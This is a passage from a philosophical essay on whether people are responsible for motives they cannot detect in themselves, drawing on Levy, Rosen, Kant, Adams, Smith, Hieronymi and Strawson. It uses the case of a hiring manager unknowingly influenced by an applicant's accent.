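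The relevant fact must be "personally available" to people for them to be responsible, though they do not have to be thinking about it. They must be able to recall it easily, from any of a wide range of ordinary cues and without a leading question, and it must be guiding what they do. Levy described a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. As she dresses, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is guiding her choice, but she has seen her husband and looked at the calendar that week without remembering, so she cannot recall it easily. Levy did not think her choice of necklace showed that she was responsible for forgetting.

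Levy bases his requirement of consciousness on global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of what consciousness does. According to the theory, the brain makes conscious information available to many of its systems at once, including those for planning, memory and speech. Unconscious information reaches far fewer of them. Levy inferred that people can check a fact against their full range of beliefs, values and goals only if they are conscious of it.

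He used this claim against two kinds of theory that usually don't require consciousness for responsibility. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for acts that express their values. Levy replied that an act cannot express someone's values if the fact that makes it wrong never came into contact with those values. Others hold that people are responsible for acts they control, where control means responding to reasons. Levy replied that nobody can respond to a fact as a reason without being aware of it.

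Levy concluded that people are responsible less often than is commonly thought, though his consciousness thesis allows for responsibility in many cases. He had argued in an earlier book that luck rules out responsibility altogether. He hoped the consciousness thesis would be easier to accept than that argument and would still spare some people unjust blame.

### The sleepwalking killer

On 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from his couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and told officers he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe wounds to his own hands only after he got there. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of it, two sleep studies found abnormalities,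 and he got on very well with his in-laws. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Levy thought that Parks was following "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements that can run without consciousness once triggered. People can do surprisingly complicated things this way. Another sleepwalker, who had taken a sleeping pill, sent three e-mails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and remembered nothing. But a script responds only to what the person has learned to handle automatically, such as the layout of streets. Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent woman, or that she was begging him to stop. Neither fact could conflict with his values, so Levy concluded that the killing did not express those values. Parks also lacked control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Perhaps some reason would have stopped him, but he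 was not responding to reasons in any intelligible pattern.

King and Carruthers agreed that Parks was not responsible but disagreed about why. During sleepwalking, the brain pathways that control movement are active while most areas involved in decisions and evaluation are shut down. Parks therefore lacked both consciousness and working values, so his case cannot show which of the two mattered. A better test would be someone awake whose values affect what she does without her being conscious of it.

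King and Carruthers thought that this happens all the time. A guest absorbed in conversation at a party may notice someone across the room saying her name. Her brain must have been monitoring the other conversations and rated her name important enough to interrupt. They suggested that the forgotten anniversary could have the same explanation. The calendar may have stirred the woman's knowledge of the date, but her brain ranked it below her plans with friends, so she never became aware of it. Her husband might then be right to say that she did not care enough, though they accepted that one lapse cannot establish this. It would also matter whether she was preoccupied by a crisis at work or by her fantasy football team.

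They applied the same reasoning to parents who forget a child in a hot car and are devastated afterwards. If the thought of the child began to surface but a meeting took priority, such parents may have lacked proper concern at that moment. This is hard to accept, and there is another explanation. The brain can misjudge what deserves attention by the person's own standards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A lapse of that kind would be a mistake about the parent's priorities and would not express them. So values can operate unconsciously, which weakens Levy's case, but we cannot tell from a lapse alone whether they did.

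Both sides assume that Parks was not responsible at all. In *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci instead classed him as a marginal agent, for whom only some of the responses that go with responsibility are appropriate.

### Knowing the act without knowing the motive

Even if Levy is right, his thesis excuses fewer people than the evidence about hidden motives might suggest. In a 1973 experiment, students at Princeton's seminary walked across campus to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and passed an actor slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. The students probably did not realise how much the hurry was affecting them, but Levy still held them responsible, because they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help.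 A student who thought the man was merely resting would be excused by that mistake, whether or not he understood his own motives.

In most wrongs, people know what makes the act wrong, whether or not they understand why they do it. Thieves usually know that they are taking other people's property, and liars know that what they say is false. A hidden motive can excuse people only if the act would have been acceptable with a better motive. For example, a father may forbid his daughter to go on a trip because he is jealous of her friends, but sincerely believe that he is worried about her safety. If the trip really was somewhat risky, nothing he knew about his decision made it wrong. Levy excuses people with hidden prejudices on similar grounds.

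Even in such cases, people may know something else that counts against what they are doing. The manager may not have known her motive for rejecting the man, but she may have seen that he was clearly the best applicant. The excuse is therefore strongest in close decisions, where either choice would have been defensible and only the motive was at fault.

Awareness can also increase a person's blame without being necessary for it. King and Carruthers compared a person who carefully chooses the most hurtful words with one who snaps the same words after a hard day. They thought both are to blame, but the first more so. On this view, the manager's ignorance might reduce her blame but not remove it.

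### If decisions are never conscious

In *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2012) had earlier made the more radical argument that evidence from cognitive science suggests there are no conscious judgements, decisions or evaluations. This fits Carruthers's view that people know their own decisions only by inferring them from inner speech and similar evidence.

Some theories hold people responsible only for what they consciously judge, choose or endorse. If nobody ever does these things consciously, such theories imply that nobody is responsible for anything. King and Carruthers proposed that philosophers check whether their theories would still hold if this were discovered, and design them so that they do not depend on conscious attitudes. They did not conclude that responsibility is an illusion. Shoemaker's account of answerability, as Smith understood it, looks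 vulnerable to such a discovery because it requires people to be aware of the judgement behind an attitude.

Levy, in *A role for consciousness after all*, replied that philosophers need not worry about this evidence, because responsibility requires awareness of what an attitude is about, however people come by it. On this view, if the manager correctly infers from her own inner speech that she is rejecting someone for his accent, she has the awareness that responsibility requires. Peters (2014), in *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*, found Levy's reply unsatisfactory and proposed tying responsibility to consciously deciding to act.

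Levy's reply seems to answer the sweeping conclusion, since a patient who learns from a scan that her leg is broken knows it as well as one who feels the break. But the reply also makes it harder to use ignorance of a motive as an excuse. If people learn their motives by interpreting evidence, the manager's mistake is like a doctor's misreading of a chart, and others can ask whether the manager was careless.

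### Blame for failing to know oneself

Ignorance is a poor excuse for people who caused it themselves, as John did if he threw away the treadmill's instructions without reading them. The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) called such an earlier failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves people unaware that what they later do is wrong. Tracing means following blame back to that failure.

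People can also keep themselves ignorant of their own motives. Suppose a colleague told the manager last year that she hired only people who sounded like her, and the manager refused to look at her records. Others might blame her for the rejection because she refused. But tracing blame to an earlier choice works only if the precaution she neglected would have helped. People are bad at detecting influences like an accent by introspection, so honest reflection might have left her as confident as before. She would have done better to check her past decisions or let someone else conduct the interviews.

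People also do not have to take every precaution they can. Rosen described a walker who strays onto private land despite watching carefully for signs. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but nobody expects that of an ordinary walker. Similarly, the manager may have a duty to examine her motives for hiring decisions but not for choosing a sandwich.

Even when someone did fail earlier, that failure may be too small to explain the blame. King and Carruthers cite George Sher's example of someone who takes a dog on errands on a hot day and then forgets it in the car. Forgetting the dog is much worse than bringing it, so the decision to bring it cannot account for all the blame.

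### Rosen's regress

Tracing also raises the question of whether the earlier failure was itself innocent. Rosen developed this into a sceptical argument, which FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructed in detail. Its main steps are:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for an earlier failure that caused it.
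3. If they did not know that the earlier failure was wrong, they were ignorant then too, and the same question arises again.
4. So blame must always begin with someone knowingly doing what they believe they should not do, all things considered.

If the manager knew she ought to check her records and chose not to, she acted against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, and the tracing can stop there. But if she took her colleague's remark for a joke, she did not know that she was neglecting anything. She would then be to blame only if an even earlier failure explained her complacency, and there may not have been one.

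Rosen's argument covers ignorance of what matters as well as ignorance of fact. He imagined Bonnie, who takes a taxi that had stopped for a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but she thinks other people's interests count for very little. Rosen classed this as ignorance of how much those interests matter. If he is right, almost everyone who does wrong without akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) does so from ignorance, and often the ignorance is not their fault.

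In a later version of the argument, Rosen added that nobody can confidently identify akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, either, because of the "opacity of the mind". People who seem to have done this may have briefly changed their minds. Eric Poehlman, who falsified data at the University of Vermont, said in court that it had come to seem right because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. Rosen concluded that no one is ever justified in being confident that a particular person is to blame. Hidden motives support his scepticism because they can both leave people ignorant that they are doing wrong and prevent anyone from finding out whether they knew.

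FitzPatrick thought that this last step was the weakest. When he ate ice cream despite his high cholesterol and the two helpings he had already had that week, he knew he should not. Guilt felt during the act is often good evidence of akrasia, because people who think they are acting well have nothing to feel guilty about, though some people feel guilty out of habit. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, added that doubts like Rosen's would also undermine judgements that people deserve praise. These replies give reason to think that some people are to blame, but they do not show that the manager is, because the manager felt no guilt and saw no conflict.

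### Replies to the regress

One reply is that people can know they are doing wrong without consciously thinking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan, who wants to fit in with friends who oppose taxes. She persuades herself that she does not have to pay hers, but unconsciously still believes she should. Defenders of this reply say she is to blame because she acts against that belief. This reply works well for cases of self-deception, but the manager may have had no hidden belief that she was being unfair.

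Alexander Guerrero's proposal covers more cases. He argued that people can be to blame for taking a moral risk even if they are not at fault for being unsure whether the act is wrong. An interviewer who has learned that people in her role often respond to accents without noticing knows that she may do so too. If she then relies on her impressions when she could easily use a safer method, she can be to blame even though she does not know her motive. A manager who had never heard of the problem would be harder to blame on this basis.

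FitzPatrick argued that ignorance can also be blameworthy when it comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism, provided that the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. On FitzPatrick's view, Potter can be blamed even if he never realises that he is neglecting his moral education. Levy objected that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to question himself if he sees no reason to. The objection has some force, but it implies that people are less to blame the more complacent they are.

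Other philosophers hold that people can be to blame for what they should and could have been aware of, even if they did nothing wrong earlier. Sher described Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She bore it no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes was reasonable, but she seems to be to blame because she was capable of remembering. It is less clear whether the manager is to blame. She should have judged the man fairly, but noticing the accent's influence would have required abilities that most people seem to lack.

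Others reject the awareness requirement because they think blame depends on how much people care about others' interests. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Björnsson described Vera, who knows that a vase may be behind a museum door but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it. She seems to be to blame because she cares too little about the damage, even if she never doubted that she was in the right. On this view, there is no need to find an earlier act of akrasia. Philosophers can therefore avoid Rosen's scepticism, but each way of doing so excuses a different set of people.

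### Kant on the duty to know oneself

Immanuel Kant thought people could never be certain that their motives were good, but that they still had to examine them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* he wrote that even the most strenuous self-examination cannot "get entirely behind our covert incentives". Someone who makes a great sacrifice may find no motive except duty, but a hidden impulse of self-love could still have been the real cause. But in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* he called knowing one's own heart the first command of all duties to oneself. Kant also held that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, so he seems to contradict himself.

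Halper's *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* compares several attempts to resolve this problem. Jeanine Grenberg argues that people have a duty to strive for self-knowledge, not to attain it. Kant described moral perfection in the same way. But a person either acted from duty or did not, and Halper finds it hard to see how anyone could make partial progress towards knowing which.

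Owen Ware suggests that the duty is to examine oneself sincerely, since people can know whether they have looked at their conduct with due care even though they may not know whether their motives are pure. But careful self-examination is a sign of good character, so anyone who could be sure of having done it would have evidence of what Kant said was hidden. People can also deceive themselves about how careful they have been.

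Emer O'Hagan takes the duty to be about seeing what morality requires in a particular situation. She imagines a woman who believes in helping others. The woman sees a colleague, Ted, struggling with his office door while carrying books and hot coffee, realises that she will miss the lift if she stops, and suddenly decides that she owes him nothing. Halper agrees that this is a failure of self-knowledge, but thinks that if the woman later saw that she should have helped, she would also learn that she had been selfish, which would be knowledge of her motive.

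Two other readings narrow the range of motives that Kant thought were hidden from people. Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, argues that people who act from duty are conscious of the moral law determining their will, and that motives become obscure when people act badly. Halper argues almost the reverse, that people can know their moral failures and that Kant denied only that they could know they had acted from duty. He cites Kant's remark that the moral purity of any deed remains hidden from the person who did it. He also points out that someone can feel respect for morality while acting from another motive.

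Halper's reading fits these passages better, but it must not imply that people can detect every bad motive. If they could, a thorough search that found none would prove that their motives were good. Halper avoids this conclusion by accepting that self-deception remains possible and that the search for one's failings never ends.

On his reading, Kant's doubts count against taking credit for good motives more than against blame for bad ones. The manager could not be sure that she had ever hired anyone purely out of fairness, but she could still discover that she had rejected someone unfairly, and she would have a duty to try. On Ware's reading, by contrast, she would have done what the duty of self-knowledge required if she had examined her decision with due care, even if she still missed the accent's influence.

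## The view that our attitudes are ours to answer for, known or not

The arguments for excusing the manager assume that she is to blame only if she knew what made the rejection wrong or should have taken more care to find out. Some philosophers think she can be responsible even if neither is true. They hold that people are responsible for their attitudes, including those they didn't choose or notice, because attitudes express what people take to be true or important. If the manager thinks less of people who speak like the applicant, then on this view she is responsible for that opinion, however carefully she examined herself.

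### Adams on unjust anger

People cannot become angry, or stop being angry, just by deciding to. If they were responsible only for what they do voluntarily, nobody could be blamed simply for being angry. Robert Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, thought that people clearly can be blamed for this, and concluded that some faults are involuntary. He counted jealousy, hatred, contempt and a lack of concern for other people's welfare among them.

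Adams held that anger can deserve blame in itself, contrary to the obvious reply that only the shouting does. He imagined a man who is furious with another person for no good reason but does not hit, insult or speak ill of them. The restraint is to the man's credit, but the anger is still a fault. It also does harm by spoiling relations between the two people and stopping him from thinking fairly about the other when that may matter. He is to blame for these effects even if they come only from his anger and not from anything he chose to do.

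Self-righteousness is a harder case for anyone who wants to blame only conduct. Two people may wrong each other about equally, although one behaves badly and the other almost perfectly. The second does his duty largely because he wants to be above the first. He thinks he would like the other person to improve, but he would hate to lose his superior position. His contempt shows in his face and in the kind things he never thinks to say. Nobody can tell him that he should have acted differently, because he does what he ought to do. His fault is his motive, which he may not know he has and probably could not get rid of by deciding to.

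Many philosophers would trace blame for an attitude back to earlier choices. Adams tested this idea on the case of a man who realises that he resents a woman who has made great sacrifices for him. He resents her because he hates to be in anyone's debt. Perhaps he once treated her badly and this made the resentment worse, but he treated her badly because he was already ungrateful. Perhaps he should have fought the feeling sooner, but he did not know he had it. Ignorance is sometimes an excuse, as when a householder ignores termites he had no reason to suspect. But the man should have known about his ingratitude, and presumably he missed it because he cared more about thinking well of himself than about knowing the truth, which is another fault he did not choose.

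A similar search through a person's past led Rosen to scepticism about blame. Adams concluded instead that the search is unnecessary. If a man really is incapable of gratitude, saying so already charges him with a fault, and we don't need to find anything he did to become that way.

For the same reason, failing to recognise a bad attitude does not excuse it. Self-righteous people are especially unlikely to recognise theirs, since thinking too well of oneself is part of being self-righteous. Knowledge affects how much others blame someone, but only because of what he does with it. A man who knows he is jealous and does nothing about it seems worse than one who has never noticed, while one who struggles against it seems better. Adams thought blame may be especially severe for someone who keeps denying an attitude after others have shown him the evidence.

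Adams's explanation of why the ungrateful man missed his ingratitude does not fit every hidden motive. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings were probably not protecting a good opinion of themselves. But Adams's argument does not depend on that explanation, because he held that ingratitude is blameworthy however the person came to be unaware of it.

He thought that only some responses to wrongdoing are appropriate responses to an attitude. In his view, the state, or even a club, should punish people only for voluntary conduct. Reproach is different because it requires no authority. Children, for example, may sometimes reproach their parents.

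Adams did not think that people are responsible for every undesirable condition they are in. He tentatively suggested that they are responsible for a state of mind if it is about something and they are responding, consciously or not, to information rich enough for them to appreciate that thing's moral importance. Hunger and many of a young child's feelings do not meet these conditions. An officer raised in the Hitler Youth is responsible for his contempt for civilians because he knows that they are human beings, even if nobody ever told him that they have rights. Adams thought that such an upbringing gives the officer a claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame.

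### The judgements behind attitudes

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that people are responsible for their attitudes but not their illnesses because many attitudes are "judgment-sensitive". As Levy (2005) explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an ideally rational person would have such an attitude when, and only when, she judged that there was sufficient reason for it. Fear is usually like this. Someone who learns that the snake in the grass is a rubber toy normally stops being afraid of it, but learning that lunch is an hour away doesn't stop someone from being hungry. It therefore makes sense to ask people to justify their fears or political opinions, but not their height.

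Angela Smith (2008) defended a similar account in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*. She held that people are responsible for an attitude if it reflects their judgement about what reasons they have, even a hasty or mistaken judgement, so that others could in principle ask them to defend it. She held that they are also responsible for what they notice and what they forget, because these tend to reflect what they think is important.

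In a 2005 article, Smith gave the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. She had not chosen to forget it or meant to hurt her friend. When she realised a few days later, she rang to apologise, and neither of them doubted that she was responsible. Levy objected that she was responsible only if she could reasonably have been expected to take some step beforehand to make remembering more likely. Smith replied that friends expect one another to remember, not just to take such steps. She added that if someone forgot to take those steps, Levy would have to look for an even earlier precaution, and she saw no point at which he could stop.

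A pattern of lapses is better evidence of what someone cares about than a single one. Marina Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, describes someone deciding whom to promote who forgets both the male candidate's mistakes and the accomplishments of women and Black employees. Nobody intends such errors, but if they keep favouring the same people, they are hard to explain unless the person deciding has some view about who is likely to be good at the job.

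Smith thought moral criticism differs from an unwelcome description because it calls for a reply. Calling a man ugly may hurt him, but it gives him nothing to defend. Calling him selfish challenges him to justify how he weighs other people's interests, or to admit that he is at fault. She therefore took answerability to be the basic kind of responsibility. Disappointment, resentment and open rebuke all presuppose that others can ask the person for a justification.

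Smith held that people are answerable in this sense if they had reasons and can fairly be expected to defend them, even if they have forgotten those reasons or never reflected on them. She pointed out that most racists do not think of themselves as racist. They are still responsible for their racism because they are responsible for the attitudes that make it up, such as contempt for people of other races.

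Her account works only if there is a judgement behind the attitude, and Shoemaker doubted that there always is. His example was a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she thinks he is worthless. Smith suggested that the mother is responding to their shared history, since she would probably not feel this way about a son she had given up at birth and never seen again. But Smith admitted she could not prove that every such feeling rests on a judgement.

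The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research raises a similar doubt. He argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and justify them afterwards. Smith replied that a quick intuition may contain a judgement, and that no experiment had yet shown whether it does. The manager's case depends on this question, because her reaction to the accent was probably quick and unreflective.

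### Huckleberry Finn

If people can be to blame for bad motives they do not recognise, they should also be able to earn praise for good ones. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defended this idea in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, using Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim wrongs Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Two armed men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he cannot betray Jim and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels guilty and attributes what he did to weakness.

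Huck is wrong about his motive as well as about slavery. Arpaly argued that Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, through spending time with him and talking about Jim's hopes and fears. This is why he cannot hand Jim over, and also why he is right not to. Huck therefore acts for a good reason, although he would never call it one, and he deserves praise. He would deserve much less praise if he had lied only because he was afraid of the men.

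Adams had made a similar but more general point. He thought people's impulses are often better than their principles, and that people who could make all their feelings fit their principles would easily become fanatics.

The example is of limited help with the manager, because she is ignorant of more than Huck is. Huck knows that Jim is his friend and what will happen to Jim if the men catch him. All he misses is that these facts make it right to help. Even Levy, who requires awareness of the facts that give an act its moral significance, could therefore agree that Huck deserves praise. The manager, however, is unaware of the influence that makes her decision wrong.

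### Hieronymi on reflection and control

Pamela Hieronymi, in *Reflection and Responsibility* (2013), argued that the ability to examine our own minds and change what we find is the wrong kind of control to base responsibility on. Many philosophers think this ability is what makes people responsible in a way that animals are not. On their view, someone who cannot detect a motive would seem to lack the control that responsibility for it requires.

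People control ordinary things by thinking about how those things should be and then making them that way, as when someone rearranges a room. Examining and changing one's own mind seems to be another action of this kind. But philosophers appealed to it to explain why people are responsible for their actions, and a further action cannot explain that, because the person's responsibility for it would also need explaining.

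Hieronymi proposed that people are responsible for what they do and think because they have settled a question. Someone who leaves a conference early has settled whether to leave, and someone who believes that the butler did it has settled whether he did. Others can then ask for their reasons. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer, just as "none" is when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket, a comparison Hieronymi took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A sincere answer can also be wrong, but the request for reasons still applies because it requires only that the person settled the question, not that she can say correctly how she did so.

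People cannot settle questions however they like. Suppose a man's partner is unhappy that he does not intend to marry her. To please her, he would gladly have the intention, as long as he never had to marry her. He cannot form it, because intending to marry her requires being committed to marrying her. Hieronymi thought that responsibility depends on this limit, because if people could adopt beliefs and values for their benefits, these would not reveal what people took to be true or important.

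People can manage their attitudes better when they are aware of them. Hieronymi therefore distinguished two ways of being responsible for an attitude. She imagined being impatient with less gifted people and treating their inability as stubbornness. She would be responsible for the impatience itself, even if she was unaware of it, because it expresses a view of those people. She might also be negligent for failing to keep it in check, but only if she had earlier evidence that she was prone to it.

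She still had to explain why responsible beings generally seem able to reflect on themselves. She suggested that showing someone respect or disrespect requires understanding that they can rightly expect things of you. A being that can think about other people's expectations can presumably think about its own mind too. A cat can do neither, which may be why nobody seriously resents a selfish cat. On this explanation, people must be able to reflect to have relationships in which resentment makes sense, but they can be responsible for an attitude they have never reflected on.

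### A bad trait or a blameworthy person

Levy agreed that people's attitudes reveal what they are like, but he denied that people are to blame for everything bad they reveal. He used the example of Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Afterwards Gage was dissolute and antisocial. Scanlon's account implies that Gage became responsible for his new attitudes once the change was permanent, if he did not reject them. Levy thought that Gage had become disagreeable but not blameworthy.

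He also imagined a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse and may later change it back. On Scanlon's account, the man would be responsible for his new attitudes if the change were permanent but not if it were temporary. Whether he is to blame now would therefore depend on what the neuroscientist does later, which seems absurd.

Smith accepted that a vicious dog is bad without being blameworthy, because the dog makes no judgement about whether its victim matters. A cruel adult, however, judges that another person's pain is no reason to stop. Calling that judgement bad while refusing to hold her responsible for it would mean treating her as someone to manage or train rather than reason with, which Smith found patronising and disrespectful.

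Smith also distinguished being responsible for becoming cruel from being responsible for the cruel judgements one makes now. Robert Harris, who murdered two young men, had suffered horrific abuse as a child. He may not have been responsible for becoming the man he was, but Smith held that he was responsible for his judgements. She allowed that people may deserve milder criticism if a brutal upbringing made it harder for them to see why others matter.

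This is a good answer for ordinary adults, who can listen to criticism and reconsider. It is less convincing for Gage, because his injury damaged his impulse control and his sense of what was appropriate, and it is unclear how far anyone could have reasoned with him. Adams allowed for an exception when hypnosis, insanity or something similar keeps people from being themselves.

Smith also accepted that what people could know affects whether they are blameworthy, which narrows her disagreement with Levy, but she thought it did not affect whether they are responsible. On her view, if plants turned out to feel pain, people who had walked on them would not be to blame, because they had no reason to suspect it.

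### Reasons a person cannot find

On Smith's account, the demand on the manager is mainly to reassess the judgement that counted the applicant's accent against him, and to give it up or apologise if she cannot defend it. She could do that after learning about the judgement from her hiring records, even if she never found it by introspection. The demand therefore need not be unfair, even though she cannot tell the applicant why his accent counted against him.

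The complaint may instead be that blame is unfair. Resentment is unpleasant to receive, and people often think it unfair to burden others with something they had no chance to avoid. Hieronymi thought that this confuses resentment with a penalty. She compared resentment to distrust, which is also unpleasant. If a person is unreliable, the fact that she never had a chance to become reliable does not by itself make it unfair to distrust her, because distrust is a response to what she is like, just as resentment is a response to disregard.

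She described a chauvinist whose self-esteem depends on being male and who lives where nobody has ever questioned his attitudes. He could not have done better by paying attention and trying harder. A woman he treats with disrespect can still resent him for it, as long as her resentment does not include the thought that he could have done better by trying.

Hieronymi also denied that moral demands adjust to each person's abilities. In her view, they are like a hymn, which has to suit a typical congregation even though a few members will sing it badly, rather than an opera, which can be written for particular singers.

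The comparison with distrust is inexact. Distrusting someone partly means predicting what she will do, and the prediction can be correct whatever made her unreliable. Resentment is closer to an accusation, and many people would withdraw an accusation if they learned that the person could not have done better. Hieronymi also set punishment aside, so the argument covers only attitudes such as resentment. It does not show that an employer could fairly discipline the manager for a motive she could not detect.

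### Whether a hidden motive belongs to the real self

People who discover a prejudice in themselves sometimes say that it is not who they really are. *Responsibility and the shallow self* (Reis-Dennis, 2017) surveys several theories that tie responsibility to a person's "deep" self, and some of them would support the manager if she said this. Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely and responsibly when they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. On this view, a drug addict who wants to be moved by his desire to stay sober is not free when his craving overcomes him. Gary Watson held that people are free and responsible when they act on what they value. The manager would be upset to learn that the accent had swayed her, so she presumably neither values the bias nor wants it to move her.

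Other philosophers define the self more broadly. Smith includes all the judgements that a person's attitudes reflect, even those the person would disown. Chandra Sripada identifies the deep self with what a person cares about, and Shoemaker includes both judgements and cares. On Smith's account, an attitude falls outside the self only if it has no connection with the person's own judgement. Smith's example is a man hypnotised to think "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, though Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him each time.

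Hieronymi denied that people are responsible only for the parts of themselves they approve of. It is hard to see why only those parts should count as the real person. Adams compared a person to a country whose courts and businesses act independently of its president. Their conduct still reflects on the country, even if the president dislikes it.

Reis-Dennis argued that blame does not depend on finding a real self, because people can be to blame for acts that reveal nothing important about them. In one example, Johnny has agreed to collect his friend Camila from the bus stop, and she rings to say that she is taking an earlier bus. A colleague then sends him an amusing video, and he watches one after another, loses track of the time and leaves her waiting in the cold. He may care about her as much as any friend would, but he still owes her an apology, and she can reasonably be angry. If she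 insists that he must not care enough, she could misjudge him.

The example is persuasive but incomplete. A driver whose tyres someone has slashed also strands his friend, but nobody blames him for it. Reis-Dennis acknowledged that distinguishing such cases from Johnny's would require a new theory of responsibility, which he did not offer.

### The manager's responsibility

On the view that Adams, Scanlon, Smith and Hieronymi share, the manager's responsibility depends on how the accent affected her, not on whether she knew that it did. If she took it as a sign that the applicant was less capable, she made a judgement about him, and others can ask her to answer for it. She had his answers and work history in front of her, so she also seems to have had the information that Adams required. Her sincere belief in fair hiring does not cancel the judgement, because people can hold conflicting attitudes.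 If the accent only tired her, she made no such judgement, though she may still owe him a second interview, as Johnny owes Camila an apology.

It would be hard to tell which of these happened. Experiments like the one with the stockings can show that something influenced people without showing whether they treated it as a reason. The manager's later reactions might give a clue. If people with the accent stop seeming less capable once she has thought about the matter and seen them do well, her attitude was probably responding to reasons all along. If the impression persists whatever she learns, her behaviour would not clearly show whether Smith or Shoemaker was right. Smith could say that part of her still takes accents as evidence of ability, and Shoemaker could say that the impression was never a judgement.

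Even if the low opinion is hers, by Hieronymi's standard she was negligent only if she had some earlier sign of the problem.

It is less certain whether the manager is to blame for the opinion itself. Adams would say that she is, since not knowing about a bad attitude is no excuse for having it. Smith's concession about the plants does not clearly cover her case. People who walk on plants have no reason to think they are doing harm, but the manager already knew that accent is no guide to competence. She did not know that she was treating it as one. If the applicant later shows her the pattern in her hiring decisions, she will lose that defence, and he could fairly reproach her more severely if she kept denying it.

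## Holding people responsible as a practice that shapes them

Most of the arguments so far depend on what was in the manager's mind when she rejected the applicant. She may have taken his accent as a sign of low ability, or she may only have found it tiring, and nobody may ever know which. Some philosophers start instead with how people blame one another and answer for themselves, and ask what this practice requires of the people who take part.

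### Strawson on resentment

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) addresses an old dispute about whether people can deserve blame if earlier causes determine everything they do. "Pessimists" thought they could not. "Optimists" replied that blame and punishment usefully regulate behaviour whether or not determinism is true. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked how people respond to one another in their everyday dealings.

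Resentment is a response to someone's ill will or indifference towards oneself. Indignation is a similar response on behalf of others, and guilt is a response to one's own conduct. Strawson thought all three rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

This explains why "I didn't know" is usually a good excuse. It shows that the injury did not come from a lack of goodwill. John did not know that the button would start the treadmill, so pressing it showed no disregard for Mary. The manager's ignorance is different, because what she failed to notice may have been her own disregard for the applicant. If the accent lowered her opinion of him, she did not treat him with proper regard, even though she did not know it. If the accent only tired her, her excuse is much better.

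Strawson contrasted excuses with cases where resentment makes no sense at all, as with small children or people with severe mental illness. People tend to take what he called the objective attitude towards them, seeing them as people to manage, treat or train. People can fight or negotiate with someone they see this way, but not quarrel or reason with them. They sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, as a relief from the strain of involvement. Strawson doubted they could keep it up for long, and thought no theory about the causes of behaviour would persuade them to.

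He included acting out "unconscious purposes" among the things that can put someone outside ordinary relationships. But he also argued that abnormality cannot be the universal condition, and nearly everyone misreads their own motives sometimes. Ordinary self-opacity therefore would not make the manager abnormal, so it could not exempt her on that ground. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Russell objected that determinism might show that normal people lack an ability that responsibility requires. Someone could make the same objection about self-opacity.

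### How blame can build the ability it assumes

A practice can be common and still be wrong, as when some societies put animals on trial. If responsibility depends on how people hold one another responsible, there has to be a way to tell good practices from bad ones.

One obvious way to judge a practice of holding people responsible is by whether it makes them behave better. In Strawson's lecture, the optimist justifies blame this way, and the pessimist objects that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for it. But McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, pointed out that Strawson ended the lecture by partly siding with the optimist. He thought it right to stress that blame influences behaviour, provided people remember that it expresses their moral attitudes and is not just a tool for controlling others.

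McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, developed this idea into a theory that responding to moral reasons is a skill. Unlike a glass's fragility, which lasts without effort, a skill gets rusty without practice, as people discover when they try to speak a language they knew as children. Practice also requires feedback. Someone learning to shoot can see where the shot landed, but people learn how to treat others largely from how others react. They have to keep learning because the standards for treating others change and people disagree about what those standards require.

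Blame is one form of this feedback. In the manager's case, it might work like this:

1. The applicant resents the rejection and tells her so. He is asking her to justify it or admit that she was wrong.
2. She looks at her past decisions, finds that she cannot justify them, and realises that she should not have trusted her impressions.
3. She feels guilty, apologises and undertakes to do better.
4. He forgives her, which shows that he thinks she can.
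5. She becomes more confident that she can treat people fairly, and more alert to the problem when she next interviews someone.

She might instead think the complaint is unfair and be indignant in return. They would then have to argue about what she owed him, and one or both might learn something.

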